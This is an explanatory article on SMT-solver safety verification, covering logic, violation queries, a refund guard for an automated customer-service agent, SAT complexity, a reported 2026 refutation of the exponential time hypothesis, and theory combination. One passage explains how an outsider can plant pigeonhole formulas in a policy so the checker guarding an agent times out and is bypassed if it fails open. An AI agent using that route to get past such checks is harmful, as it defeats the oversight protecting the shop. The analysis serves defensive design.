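# Complexity and decidability limits of SMT-based safety verification in first-order logic

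## What a solver is asked when it checks safety

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true when some of its symbols, such as + and ≤ on the whole numbers, keep their ordinary meaning. Programs that try to solve this problem are called SMT solvers, and Z3 and cvc5 are two widely used ones. Engineers use them to look for bugs in programs and chips, to check who can read a file under a cloud provider's access rules and, more recently, to decide whether an AI agent may take an action it has proposed. In each case, an engineer writes the rules of the system as a formula, adds a description of what must never happen, and uses the solver to check whether both can be true together. If they cannot, the system is safe, as far as the formula describes it.

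Two results from the theory of computation limit these checks. Even with only true/false variables, the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Once the rules contain statements about all objects in an unlimited domain, no program can answer every question correctly in finite time. Practical checks therefore use a restricted rule language or a world of limited size, so a "safe" result applies only within those limits.

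### First-order logic

Solvers take as input formulas of first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and the relations between them. A constant names one object, such as order17. A function takes objects and returns an object, as price(order17) returns a number. A predicate is true or false of objects, as in Refunded(order17). The words "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" build larger statements from simpler ones, and the two quantifiers are "for all" and "there exists". "For all x, if Refunded(x) then Paid(x)" is true when every refunded order was also paid. "There exists x such that Refunded(x)" is true when at least one order was refunded.

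These symbols have no meaning without an interpretation, which consists of a domain (a non-empty collection of objects) and a meaning for each symbol. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), an interpretation assigns each constant a member of the domain, each one-place predicate a subset of it, and each two-place predicate a set of ordered pairs. Suppose the domain is two orders, A and B, with Paid true of both and Refunded true only of B. The rule "for all x, if Refunded(x) then Paid(x)" is then true, so this interpretation is a model of the rule. If Paid were true only of A, the rule would be false, because B would have a refund but no payment. Engineers also use the word "model" for a simplified description of a real system, which is always called a "model of the system" here.

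Arithmetic needs a theory, which fixes the meaning of some symbols. Without one, even 2 + 2 = 5 can be true, because every equation is true in a domain with a single object. The choice of theory can change the answer. The formula "x > 0 and x < 1" has a solution in the real numbers, x = 1/2, but none in the integers. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), which defines the common input language for solvers, states the SMT problem for a formula φ and a theory T as the question of whether some model of T makes φ true. Symbols outside the theory are "uninterpreted" and may take any meaning.

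A formula is satisfiable if some interpretation makes it true, and unsatisfiable if none does. Over the integers, x > 3 is satisfiable (x = 4 makes it true), while "x > 3 and x < 2" is unsatisfiable. A formula is valid if every interpretation makes it true, as with x ≤ x. A set of rules entails a claim if the claim is true in every interpretation that makes the rules true. For example, x > 3 entails x ≥ 4 over the integers but not over the real numbers, where x = 3.5 is a counterexample.

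### Entailment as a search for a counterexample

A system is safe if its rules entail the safety property, meaning that the property holds whenever the rules do. Logic course notes from the University of Miami describe a direct test of entailment, using a table with one row for each interpretation, a column for each rule and a column for the claim, which here is the safety property. The claim must be true in every row where all the rules are true. But a single integer variable is enough to give the table infinitely many rows.

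To check whether the rules R entail the claim S, a solver checks whether the formula "R and not S" is unsatisfiable. R entails S exactly when no interpretation makes R true and S false. An interpretation makes S false exactly when it makes "not S" true, so R entails S exactly when no interpretation makes R and "not S" true together, which means that "R and not S" is unsatisfiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this equivalence. When R describes a system and S is its safety property, "R and not S" is called the violation query. The solver searches for a permitted action that is unsafe, and showing that none exists proves that every permitted action is safe.

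An exercise in *SMT Theories*, a chapter of cvc5's online tutorial, shows how much one such search can cover. Suppose f maps a set to itself, and applying f to x three times gives x, and so does applying it five times. Does f(x) = x follow? The possible functions can't all be listed. The solver receives the two equations and the negated claim, f(x) ≠ x. Since three applications return x, five have the same result as two, so f(f(x)) = x. Three applications then have the same result as one, so f(x) = x. This contradicts the negated claim, so the formula is unsatisfiable whatever the set and the function.

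If the claim does not follow, the search finds a counterexample. In another of the cvc5 exercises, x equals either y or z, w equals either y or z, and the question is whether x must equal w. The solver prints a model with two objects, in which x and y are one object and z and w are the other.

Negation also simplifies the typical safety property. "For all orders, the refund is at most the price" becomes "there exists an order whose refund exceeds its price", and the solver can name that order with a new constant and drop the quantifier. Any "for all" in the rules remains, and these cause most of the difficulty with quantifiers.

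### A refund guard

A shop lets an automated customer-service agent issue refunds. The code in front of the payment system contains a guard, which lets a refund through when amount ≤ price + shipping. The shop's safety rule is amount ≤ price. Does the guard enforce the rule? With all quantities as whole dollars, the violation query has five lines:

- price ≥ 0
- shipping ≥ 0
- amount ≥ 0
- amount ≤ price + shipping (the guard lets the refund through)
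- amount > price (the refund breaks the safety rule)

The solver returns sat, with a model such as price 50, shipping 5, amount 55. Anyone can check by hand that 55 is at most 50 + 5, so the guard allows it, and that 55 is more than 50, so it breaks the rule. Another solver might return different numbers, since any amount above the price and up to price plus shipping will do. The model proves that the guard and the rule disagree, but not which one is wrong. A shop that means to refund shipping would keep the guard and rewrite the rule.

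Suppose the shop keeps the rule and tightens the guard to amount ≤ price. The query now contains both amount ≤ price and amount > price. Together they imply amount < amount, which no number satisfies, so the solver returns unsat. This result covers every price, shipping cost and amount, which no test suite could do because there are infinitely many cases. On request, a solver can also return an unsat core, a subset of the query's lines that is already contradictory. Here the two inequalities on amount and price are enough, so the proof doesn't use the shipping cost.

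An unsat answer can be misleading, however, if the rules contradict each other. Suppose someone mistakenly adds price < 0 beside the existing price ≥ 0. No interpretation satisfies both, and contradictory premises entail every claim, so the query is unsat even with the old, loose guard. To detect this, the engineer can submit the rules without the violation and check that the answer is sat. An unsat core that leaves out the violation line also shows that the rules are contradictory.

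Real policies produce longer queries with the same shape. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Barrett, 2026), gives an example from Zelkova, a tool that translates access policies for Amazon's cloud into formulas for cvc5 and Z3. The policy lets anyone fetch files from a course folder if the request comes from one named private network and carries a prefix that begins with "cs240/Exam". The formula has one condition each for the action, folder, network and prefix. It also has two conditions that are not in the policy's wording, which require the request to have a network field and a prefix field.

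### Three answers and what they promise

The standard by Barrett and colleagues defines three possible responses from a solver. Sat means that the solver has found a model, and unsat means that it has established that there is none. Unknown means that the search was inconclusive, because of a time or memory limit, because the solver's method is incomplete for that kind of formula, or for some other reason. A program may still request and receive a model after unknown, but the standard requires the model to satisfy the formula only after sat. Values returned after unknown are therefore at best a candidate violation, which someone has to check against the query.

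A safety check has to turn these answers into "safe" or "not safe". It is sound if it never reports "safe" when the modelled system allows a violation, and complete if it always reports "safe" when that system allows none. Either property is easy to get alone, since a check that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A check that reports "safe" only on unsat is sound if the solver has no bugs, but it is complete only if the solver never answers unknown on an unsatisfiable query. Treating unknown as "not safe" and blocking the action, which engineers call failing closed, preserves soundness but gives up some completeness.

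The literature uses "sound" and "complete" inconsistently. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on methods for verification and program synthesis, calls a verifier sound if it outputs YES only when the system has the property, which matches the definition above. It calls a verifier complete if it outputs NO whenever the property fails, so a program that always outputs NO is both sound and complete. Specialists in model checking, the exhaustive exploration of a system's states, swap the terms. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) explains that program verification specialists call a method sound if whatever it proves is true, while model checking specialists call the same method complete because its proofs miss no bugs. The meaning of "complete" in a tool's documentation therefore depends on which community wrote it.

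Whether a solver can always answer depends on the problem. A yes/no problem is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm halts on every yes-instance but may run forever on a no-instance. For example, we can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but if it is still running after a year, we can't tell from that whether it will ever stop. Entailment in full first-order logic is also semi-decidable but not decidable.

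Decidable problems differ enormously in how much computation they require. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains those where every yes-instance has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For the loose refund guard, (50, 5, 55) is a certificate for "is there a violation?", and checking it takes an addition and a few comparisons. The class coNP contains the problems where every no-instance has such a certificate. "Does the guard enforce the rule?" is one of these, since the same three numbers prove that the answer is no. Neither definition guarantees a short certificate that no violation exists, which is the answer a safety engineer hopes for.

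### Models of the system that allow too much or too little

A solver checks a model of the shop, not the real shop with its database, staff and payment provider. What a verdict implies about the real shop depends on how the model differs from it.

An over-approximation allows every behaviour of the real system, and possibly others. If the solver answers unsat, the over-approximation contains no violation, so the real system contains none either. If it answers sat, the violation may be one that the real system can't produce. Suppose the shop in fact ships everything free. The query above, which allows any shipping ≥ 0, then over-approximates the shop, and the violation the solver finds (price 50, shipping 5, amount 55) can never happen. Such a counterexample is called spurious. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, gave a standard treatment: start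 from a coarse model, analyse each counterexample, and refine the model to exclude any that are spurious.

An under-approximation allows only behaviors that the real system also allows. Any violation in it is also a violation in the real system, so a sat result carries over, but an unsat result may not. Suppose the shop does charge for shipping, but an engineer writes shipping = 0 into the query to save time. The loose guard becomes amount ≤ price and the solver returns unsat, even though any customer who paid 5 dollars for shipping can still get the 55-dollar refund.

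Program logics have traditionally over-approximated to prove that bugs are absent. *Incorrectness Logic for Graph Programs* (2021) belongs to a newer line of work that under-approximates to prove that bugs are present, in the hope that reasoning about only some of a program's paths will scale better. Some methods use both kinds of approximation. *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (2022) replaces each quantified formula with a quantifier-free one over a finite set of objects, and builds an over-approximating and an under-approximating version of the query. It proves that if the over-approximating version is unsatisfiable, the original has no solution in any domain, not just the finite one the method constructed.

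Some models of a system can both miss real violations and report false ones. A common example is a model that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers. Suppose the shop pays refunds of 0.1 and then 0.2 from an account holding 0.3. Over the real numbers the balance ends at zero, so the rule "the balance never falls below zero" holds. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic the balance ends at about −0.00000000000000003, so the rule fails. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* warns that simple programs that are correct over the real numbers can behave oddly, even fatally, because of rounding. It accepts the shortcut for tools that only point programmers to probable bugs, but calls it risky for anyone who wants assurance that a program is correct.

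### Where doubt enters

The solver may fail to answer, either because it runs out of time on a formula that is decidable but hard or because it has no complete method for the formula. This is the most visible kind of doubt, because the solver returns "unknown". A system that fails closed then delays or refuses refunds instead of incurring losses.

The model of the system may be too narrow, in which case the solver answers a smaller question than the one intended. The query for the tightened guard, for example, describes only one refund. A customer who obtains two refunds of 50 dollars on the same 50-dollar item satisfies amount ≤ price both times and receives 100 dollars. The unsat verdict is still correct, but it covers only single refunds. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (2018) describes a similar limitation in tools that look for races, which are errors that arise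 when two threads of a program access the same data at once. Tools that claim soundness typically prove it under assumptions, for instance that the whole program is available for inspection and that its threads take turns in an orderly way. Within those assumptions the tools over-approximate the bad behaviours, but the assumptions exclude some real behaviours. The result is an over-approximation of an under-approximation, so a "safe" verdict is only as reliable as the assumptions.

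Finally, the formula may not express what its author meant, and more solving time won't reveal the error. If "price" in the query stands for the list price and the customer bought the item on sale for 40 dollars, the proof is correct but the shop still pays out 50. Such errors usually arise in translation from ordinary language, but experts also make them in their own notation. Barrett and colleagues give an example from version 2.7 of the SMT-LIB language, which lets a user write one statement about every type of object at once. An engineer asserts that, for every type A, any two objects of type A are equal. To refute this claim, one would naturally assert its negation, expecting it to mean that some type has at least two objects. But A still stands for every type in the negated line, so the line means that every type has at least two objects. The mistake is especially harmful, according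 to the standard, when testing an implication by asserting the premise and the negated conclusion, which is how a solver checks safety.

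## Why satisfiability is NP-complete, and what follows

The simplest formulas a solver accepts contain only variables that are true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes such a formula true. Most SAT solvers expect the formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause is an "or" of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation, as in (a or not b or c). In 3-SAT each clause has at most three literals.

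A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. A reduction is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, and Leonid Levin published an equivalent result in 1973.

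It is easy to show that satisfiability is in NP, because a satisfying assignment serves as the certificate. For a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 420 clauses, checking an assignment means reading at most 1,260 literals. Finding a satisfying assignment by trial could require testing 2^100 assignments, about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second.

### Turning a computation into clauses

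The other half of the proof must cover every problem in NP at once. Each of these problems has a polynomial-time program that checks certificates, so the proof describes a run of that program as a formula.

Suppose the checker runs on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a finite set of internal states and a head that reads and writes one square of a tape, then moves one square left or right. The tape starts with the instance and a proposed certificate, and the machine accepts or rejects within T steps, where T is a polynomial in the length of the instance. We can represent the run as a table in which row i shows the tape after i steps and each column is one square. The head moves at most T squares in T steps, so T + 1 columns are enough and the table has (T + 1)² cells. Each cell contains a tape symbol, and also the machine's state if the head is on that square.

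For each cell and each possible entry, the formula has a variable that is true when the cell holds that entry. The clauses require four things:

- Every cell holds exactly one entry.
- The top row shows the instance, with the head on the first square in the start state. The certificate's squares may hold any symbols.
- Each later row follows from the row above by one step of the machine.
- Some cell in the bottom row shows the accepting state, which the machine keeps once it has entered it.

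The step clauses stay small because each cell's content depends only on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. If those three cells hold a, b and c, the machine's program determines the entry d below the middle one. The corresponding clause is "the left cell does not hold a, or the middle cell does not hold b, or the right cell does not hold c, or the lower cell holds d".

For a machine with three symbols and five states, a cell has 18 possible entries (three plain symbols and fifteen pairs of symbol and state). A run of 100 steps needs 10,201 cells and so 183,618 variables. The "exactly one entry" rule takes 154 clauses per cell, or about 1.6 million. Because a row has at most one head, only 432 triples of adjacent entries are possible, and the step clauses come to about 4.3 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the formula's size. This growth is polynomial,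 so a program can write out the formula in polynomial time.

Only the symbols in the certificate's squares are left to choose. Once they are chosen, the step clauses determine every row below. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when some certificate makes the checker accept, that is, when the instance is a yes-instance.

Some of these clauses have more than three literals, but a long clause can be split using a new variable z. The clause (a or b or c or d) becomes (a or b or z) and (not z or c or d). If z is false, a or b must be true, and if z is true, c or d must be true. Repeating the split brings every clause down to at most three literals, so 3-SAT is NP-complete too.

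### Deny rules are clauses

Suppose the shop from the refund example replaces its guard with a list of deny rules, and a refund goes through unless a rule matches it. Each request has yes/no attributes, such as whether the customer has an account (a), whether the item is open (b) and whether a manager approved (c). One rule is "deny if not a and b and not c". A request gets past this rule exactly when it satisfies the clause (a or not b or c).

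Any 3-SAT formula therefore converts into a policy. Each clause becomes a deny rule whose conditions are the negations of the clause's literals. A request that no rule matches is an assignment that satisfies every clause, so deciding whether the rules permit any refund amounts to solving 3-SAT. This becomes a safety check if the safety property is that no refund goes out during a fraud investigation. The violation query is then the condition that an investigation is under way and no deny rule matches. A program that could always answer this query quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly.

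With three attributes there are eight possible requests, and a rule with three conditions blocks one of them, so blocking every request takes eight different rules. With more attributes, each such rule still blocks an eighth of all requests, but rules can block the same requests, so counting them is no longer enough to tell whether any request gets through. A random list of 420 such rules over 100 attributes would leave on average about half a million of the 10^30 possible requests unblocked. For a particular list, the checker has to find an unblocked request or prove that there are none.

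Checking one proposed refund is still trivial, since it takes a single pass through the list. The problem is difficult because the answer has to cover every possible refund.

Some restrictions on the rules make the problem tractable. If no rule has more than two conditions, the question becomes 2-SAT, which has a linear-time algorithm. Horn satisfiability allows any number of conditions but at most one "not" per rule, as in "deny if b, d, and not c". Its algorithm starts with every attribute false and changes one to true only when a rule forces the change: if b and d are true, c must be true as well. If all the conditions of a rule with no "not" become true, the list permits nothing. A policy author who can accept the limit of one "not" per rule can therefore check lists of any length quickly. Thomas Schaefer proved in 1978 that for any fixed, finite set of constraint types on true/false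 variables, the satisfiability problem is either solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete.

### Why "safe" can be harder to prove than "unsafe"

A violation of the investigation rule is a single 100-bit request, which anyone can check by running it through the list. A "safe" verdict covers all 2^100 requests. The question "is this list safe?" therefore belongs to coNP. A safe list might still have a short proof of safety. Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that a proof system with polynomial-length proofs for every unsatisfiable formula exists exactly when NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP, but no one has disproved it.

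A problem about whole numbers gives an idea of how much larger a proof that no solution exists can be than a solution. The task is to colour each number from 1 to N red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. For N = 7,824 a solution exists, and it fits in 7,824 bits. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that no solution exists for N = 7,825. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes.

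Many such proofs use a single rule of inference, resolution. From (A or x) and (B or not x), where A and B stand for the rest of each clause, resolution derives (A or B). Similarly, if the list of deny rules contains "deny if p and x" and "deny if q and not x", we can add "deny if p and q", because the list already blocks every such request whether x is true or false. A resolution proof of safety adds rules in this way until it reaches one with no conditions, which denies every request.

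In 1985 Armin Haken proved that some short formulas have only very long resolution proofs. His formulas are based on the pigeonhole principle and require n + 1 pigeons to each have their own hole when there are only n holes. In the shop, this is like requiring eleven refunds to each have their own payout slot when there are only ten slots. The formula has 110 variables, one for each refund and slot pair. Eleven clauses give every refund a slot, and 550 more stop any two refunds from sharing one. A person can see that this is impossible by counting the refunds and slots, but Haken showed that the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes.

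### How solvers search

Haken's theorem matters in practice because the standard method in SAT solvers, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), produces resolution proofs. The solver assigns a value to a variable, then finds clauses in which every literal but one is false and makes the remaining literal true. This step, unit propagation, repeats until no more literals can be set this way. If a clause becomes false, the solver identifies which choices caused the conflict, adds a clause that rules out that combination, and returns to an earlier point in the search.

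A large formula might contain the clauses (not x or y), (not x or z) and (not y or not z). If the solver has already set two unrelated variables, u and w, and now sets x to true, propagation makes y and z true, and the third clause fails. Resolving the three clauses gives "not x". The solver adds this as a new clause, discards its choices for u and w, and sets x to false for good. A plain backtracking search could repeat the same conflict under every combination of u and w.

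Every clause learned this way follows from earlier ones by resolution. When the solver returns unsat, its record of learned clauses is a resolution proof, and the run can't be much shorter than the shortest proof. So every CDCL solver takes exponential time on pigeonhole formulas, however well it chooses its variables. The theorem doesn't apply to satisfiable formulas. With eleven slots for eleven refunds, a solver typically finds an assignment at once.

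Other forms of reasoning avoid the problem. Cook gave short proofs of the pigeonhole principle in 1976 by letting resolution introduce new variables as abbreviations. A solver that can add integers can show directly that eleven refunds don't fit in ten slots. A safety property that limits a total is therefore better stated as a sum than as a list of forbidden pairs.

Like pigeonhole formulas, random formulas can be hard. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that large random 3-SAT formulas with enough clauses almost always need exponentially long resolution proofs. According to lecture notes from MIT, SAT solvers are often very efficient in practice but still take exponential time on some instances.

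Researchers can only partly explain why formulas from hardware and software are usually easy to solve. One explanation is that most of their variables depend on a few others. In a formula that describes a circuit, setting the inputs fixes every gate by propagation, so the solver has few real choices to make. Another is that a contradiction often comes from a small part of the formula. Two inequalities were enough to show that the tightened refund guard was safe, and they would still be enough in a query with ten thousand other lines. Clauses learned from such a small part tend to be short and to apply repeatedly.

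Neither explanation applies to rules written to be hard on purpose. If customers or other outsiders can add rules to a policy, one of them can hide a pigeonhole formula in it and make the checker time out. A checker that fails closed then blocks legitimate actions, while one that allows actions on a timeout lets an attacker bypass it.

### The exponential time hypothesis and its refutation

NP-completeness suggests that no polynomial algorithm exists, but it does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps for n variables. As of August 2026, the fastest known algorithm for general 3-SAT was randomised and took about 1.307^n steps, according to the problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. That equals 2^(0.386n), so the algorithm reduces the exponent by a constant factor. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured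 that no algorithm can reduce it by more than a constant factor. Their exponential time hypothesis (ETH) states that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps. Hundreds of results on the difficulty of other problems assume it.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false*, and a few hours later Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT*. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reported that AI models produced both proofs on 16 October and that each company checked its own in the proof checker Lean. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but one that still refutes ETH.

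*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms that, for every fixed clause width k, count the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables in 2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))) steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for every constant ε > 0 it eventually falls below εn.

The square root comes from a step that Anthropic's algorithm repeats, as Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The algorithm first turns the counting problem into a sum over a network of K nodes, with a table at each node and a string of bits on the link between each pair. It then rewrites the condition that two linked nodes agree on their shared bits as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs, each of which is quick to evaluate in its own order. Next it merges groups of nodes and starts again on the merged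 network. Each round squares the number of nodes the method can handle, which doubles log K, and divides the work per bit by √2, so the work per bit shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log K). The extra factor log log n in the bound comes from a preliminary step that splits a formula with many clauses into formulas with fewer.

The gain appears only at extremely large n. Even if the constant hidden in the O were 1, the new exponent would not drop below 0.386n until n reached about 2^560, and the observable universe has only around 2^266 atoms. With the real constants, Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's method is faster than the best earlier algorithms on general 3-SAT only from about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, down from about 2^(2.2 trillion) for the published version. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin's version becomes faster at about 2^420 clauses. OpenAI's main algorithm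 amounts to exhaustive search below about 2^(10.9 billion) variables.

Neither company meant its algorithm to be run, and better engineering of the same idea would not bring these sizes down to a practical range. Majdoddin proves, using an estimate that keeps only the main term of the running time, that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain an advantage on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. These comparisons are all with algorithms that have proven worst-case bounds. CDCL solvers run far faster than such bounds on typical industrial formulas, so the new method would need even larger formulas to beat them, if it ever could.

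The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported that Impagliazzo and Paturi were helping to organise an outside review of both proofs at the end of October, with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI had also asked a group that included Impagliazzo and Paturi to write their own explanations of its result. Lean had already checked the logic, so much of the work left for people was to understand the proofs. Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried by The Standard, that he would have preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain the thinking behind it.

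### What remains of the lower bounds

A stronger conjecture, the strong exponential time hypothesis, held that the savings disappear as clauses get longer, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is some width k for which k-SAT takes more than 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Since the new bound holds for every fixed k, this is false as well. Brunner and colleagues point out that one version, for formulas with clauses of any length, has not been refuted. A policy whose rules can have any number of conditions is such a formula.

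Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the satisfiability hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990. It holds that no algorithm solves CNF formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because dividing n by √(log n) reduces n less than dividing it by any fixed positive power of n would. Brunner and colleagues prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with n variables, and that most lower bounds derived from ETH still hold under it with a slightly smaller exponent. The reduction to deny rules keeps the number of variables and writes one rule per clause, so if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can check every list of deny rules over n attributes in 2^(n^0.99) steps.

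### Translation adds variables

The new bound counts the variables of a formula with short clauses, but safety queries rarely start in that form. They start as programs, arithmetic or policies with nested conditions, which a solver can treat as a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates. The University of Washington's *CSE599 Spring 2024 Notes* (2024) treat the various input formats for SAT as special cases of circuit satisfiability. A translation that Grigori Tseitin devised in the 1960s turns a circuit into short clauses by giving each gate a variable. For an "or" gate with inputs x and y and output z, the clauses are (not x or z), (not y or z) and (x or y or not z), which together make z true exactly when x or y is. The translated formula has as many solutions as the circuit has accepted inputs, and its length is proportional to the circuit's, but it has one variable for each gate in addition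 to one for each input.

A better bound in the number of variables, n, improves the bound for the original question only if the translation adds few variables. For a circuit with 100 inputs and 10,000 gates, trying every input takes 2^100 runs of the circuit. The translated formula has 10,100 variables, so even an algorithm that takes only 2^(0.05n) steps would need 2^505.

Researchers who tried to apply the refutation elsewhere met this limit within weeks. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) studies how to turn a graph into separate, fully connected groups by adding or removing at most k links. The paper transfers the gain to this problem, but it notes that a faster 3-SAT algorithm carries over in particular through reductions whose formulas stay linear in k. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a case where the gain is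 lost. The natural way to require that a set of points in a network be connected is to encode each point's parent in a tree. With n points, each parent takes about log n bits, so the formula needs about n log n variables. The new bound then gives an exponent of roughly n · √(log n) · log log n, which is worse than the exponent of n from trying every set of points. Safety rules that depend on reachability in a network have the same problem if they are encoded this way.

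### P versus NP

Whether P equals NP is still open, since the new running time is far above any polynomial. In November 2026 an Anthropic model proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about formulas built from additions and multiplications. The proof does not resolve P versus NP, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reported. If P did equal NP, proving safety would become as tractable as finding violations, because an algorithm that correctly decides whether a violation exists also decides whether none exists.

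A proof that P and NP differ has to cover every possible algorithm, including those no one has invented yet. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) rejected a published proof that SAT needs close to 2^n steps, arguing that it relied on an unwarranted assumption about how all SAT algorithms work. Haken's theorem avoids this problem because it is only about the length of resolution proofs. It therefore applies to every CDCL solver but leaves open whether some other method could prove every safe policy safe in polynomial time.

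## How the background theory changes the difficulty

Safety queries usually contain numbers, text or stored data as well as true/false attributes. Alternatives in the rules, such as "the amount is small or a manager approved", are enough to make a query NP-hard. How much difficulty the other data adds depends on the theory. Some theories add almost none, but with multiplication over the integers, no algorithm can answer every query.

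An atom is a statement with no "and", "or" or "not", such as amount ≤ price. A plain conjunction is a list of atoms and negated atoms that must all hold, like the five lines of the refund query. An arbitrary formula can combine atoms with "and", "or" and "not" in any way. The formulas in this section have no quantifiers, so each variable stands for one unknown object.

### Boolean search and theory solvers

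A solver such as Z3 splits the work between a SAT solver and one or more theory solvers. The SAT solver uses CDCL search, treating each atom as a true/false variable and looking for values that satisfy the formula's Boolean structure. A theory solver then checks whether the theory allows that combination of values. If it doesn't, the theory solver returns a clause that rules out the combination, and the SAT solver searches again.

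In *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues work through the query "x > 0 or y > 0" together with "x + y < 0". The SAT solver has to make x + y < 0 true. It may then make both x > 0 and y > 0 true, since it treats them as unrelated variables. The arithmetic solver finds that two positive numbers can't have a negative sum and returns the clause "not x > 0, or not y > 0". The SAT solver changes y > 0 to false, and the arithmetic solver accepts the result, for example with x = 1 and y = −2. The arithmetic solver can also derive that y > 0 is false as soon as x + y < 0 and x > 0 are true, so the SAT solver avoids the wrong guess.

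The difficulty of deciding an arbitrary formula depends largely on the difficulty of deciding a conjunction. A formula with k atoms has at most 2^k combinations of truth values, so an algorithm that decides conjunctions can decide any formula by checking each combination. If a theory's conjunctions are in P or NP, its arbitrary formulas are in NP, because a certificate can include the right combination. Arbitrary formulas are also NP-hard in any theory that allows two different objects, since replacing each Boolean variable of a SAT formula with an atom x = y on two new variables gives an equivalent query.

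### Combining theories

Many queries need several theories at once. Suppose x and y are the prices of two orders, and f(x) is the fee that a payment provider charges on a price x. The shop doesn't know how the provider computes the fee, so f is an uninterpreted function, and the solver may assume only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The query has three lines:

- x ≤ y
- y ≤ x
- f(x) ≠ f(y)

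The arithmetic solver finds x ≤ y and y ≤ x satisfiable, and the equality solver finds f(x) ≠ f(y) satisfiable because x and y might differ. Together, the three constraints are unsatisfiable. To detect this, the arithmetic solver derives x = y and passes it to the equality solver, which then derives f(x) = f(y), contradicting f(x) ≠ f(y).

The equality solver puts equal terms in the same group. Given a = f(f(a)), a = f(f(f(a))) and a ≠ f(a), it starts with the groups {a, f(f(a)), f(f(f(a)))} and {f(a)}. Since a and f(f(a)) are equal, f(a) and f(f(f(a))) must also be equal, so f(a) joins the larger group. That makes a equal to f(a), which contradicts a ≠ f(a).

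When a formula mixes theories, the solver first separates them by naming subterms. *Combining Theory Solvers* (Bjørner, 2025) gives the example b + 2 = c together with f(read(write(a, b, 3), c − 2)) ≠ f(c − b + 1). Here write(a, b, 3) is the array a after a program stores 3 at position b, and read looks up a position. The name p stands for the position c − 2, r for the value that read returns, and s for c − b + 1. Arithmetic gives p = b and s = 3. From p = b, the array solver derives r = 3. The equality solver then has r = s, which contradicts f(r) ≠ f(s), so the query is unsatisfiable.

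Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen proposed this method of combining solvers in 1979. Their theorem covers two decidable theories that share no symbol except = and are both stably infinite, which means that every satisfiable quantifier-free formula also has an infinite model. Stable infiniteness is needed because each solver finds its own model and, according to the lecture slides *Theory Combination*, the two models must have the same size and agree on which shared variables are equal.

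The theory of fixed-width bit-vectors, which models machine integers, is not stably infinite. Suppose x is a 2-bit number, f maps 2-bit numbers to 2-bit numbers, and the query requires x, f(x), f(f(x)), f(f(f(x))) and f(f(f(f(x)))) to be five different values. The query is unsatisfiable because there are only four 2-bit numbers. But the equality solver finds an interpretation with five objects, and the bit-vector solver finds no violated constraint. They share only the variable x, so they have no equality to exchange, and both would report that their part is satisfiable. Z3 avoids the problem by turning bit-vectors into true/false variables for the SAT solver.

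Later methods require a stronger property of one theory instead of requiring both to be stably infinite, as *Characterizing Sets of Theories That Can Be Disjointly Combined* (2025) describes. *Being polite is not enough (and other limits of theory combination)* (Toledo, Przybocki and Zohar, 2025) proves that every assumption of Nelson–Oppen and of three of its successors is necessary. If any one assumption of a method is dropped, no general method can combine every pair of theories that satisfies the remaining ones.

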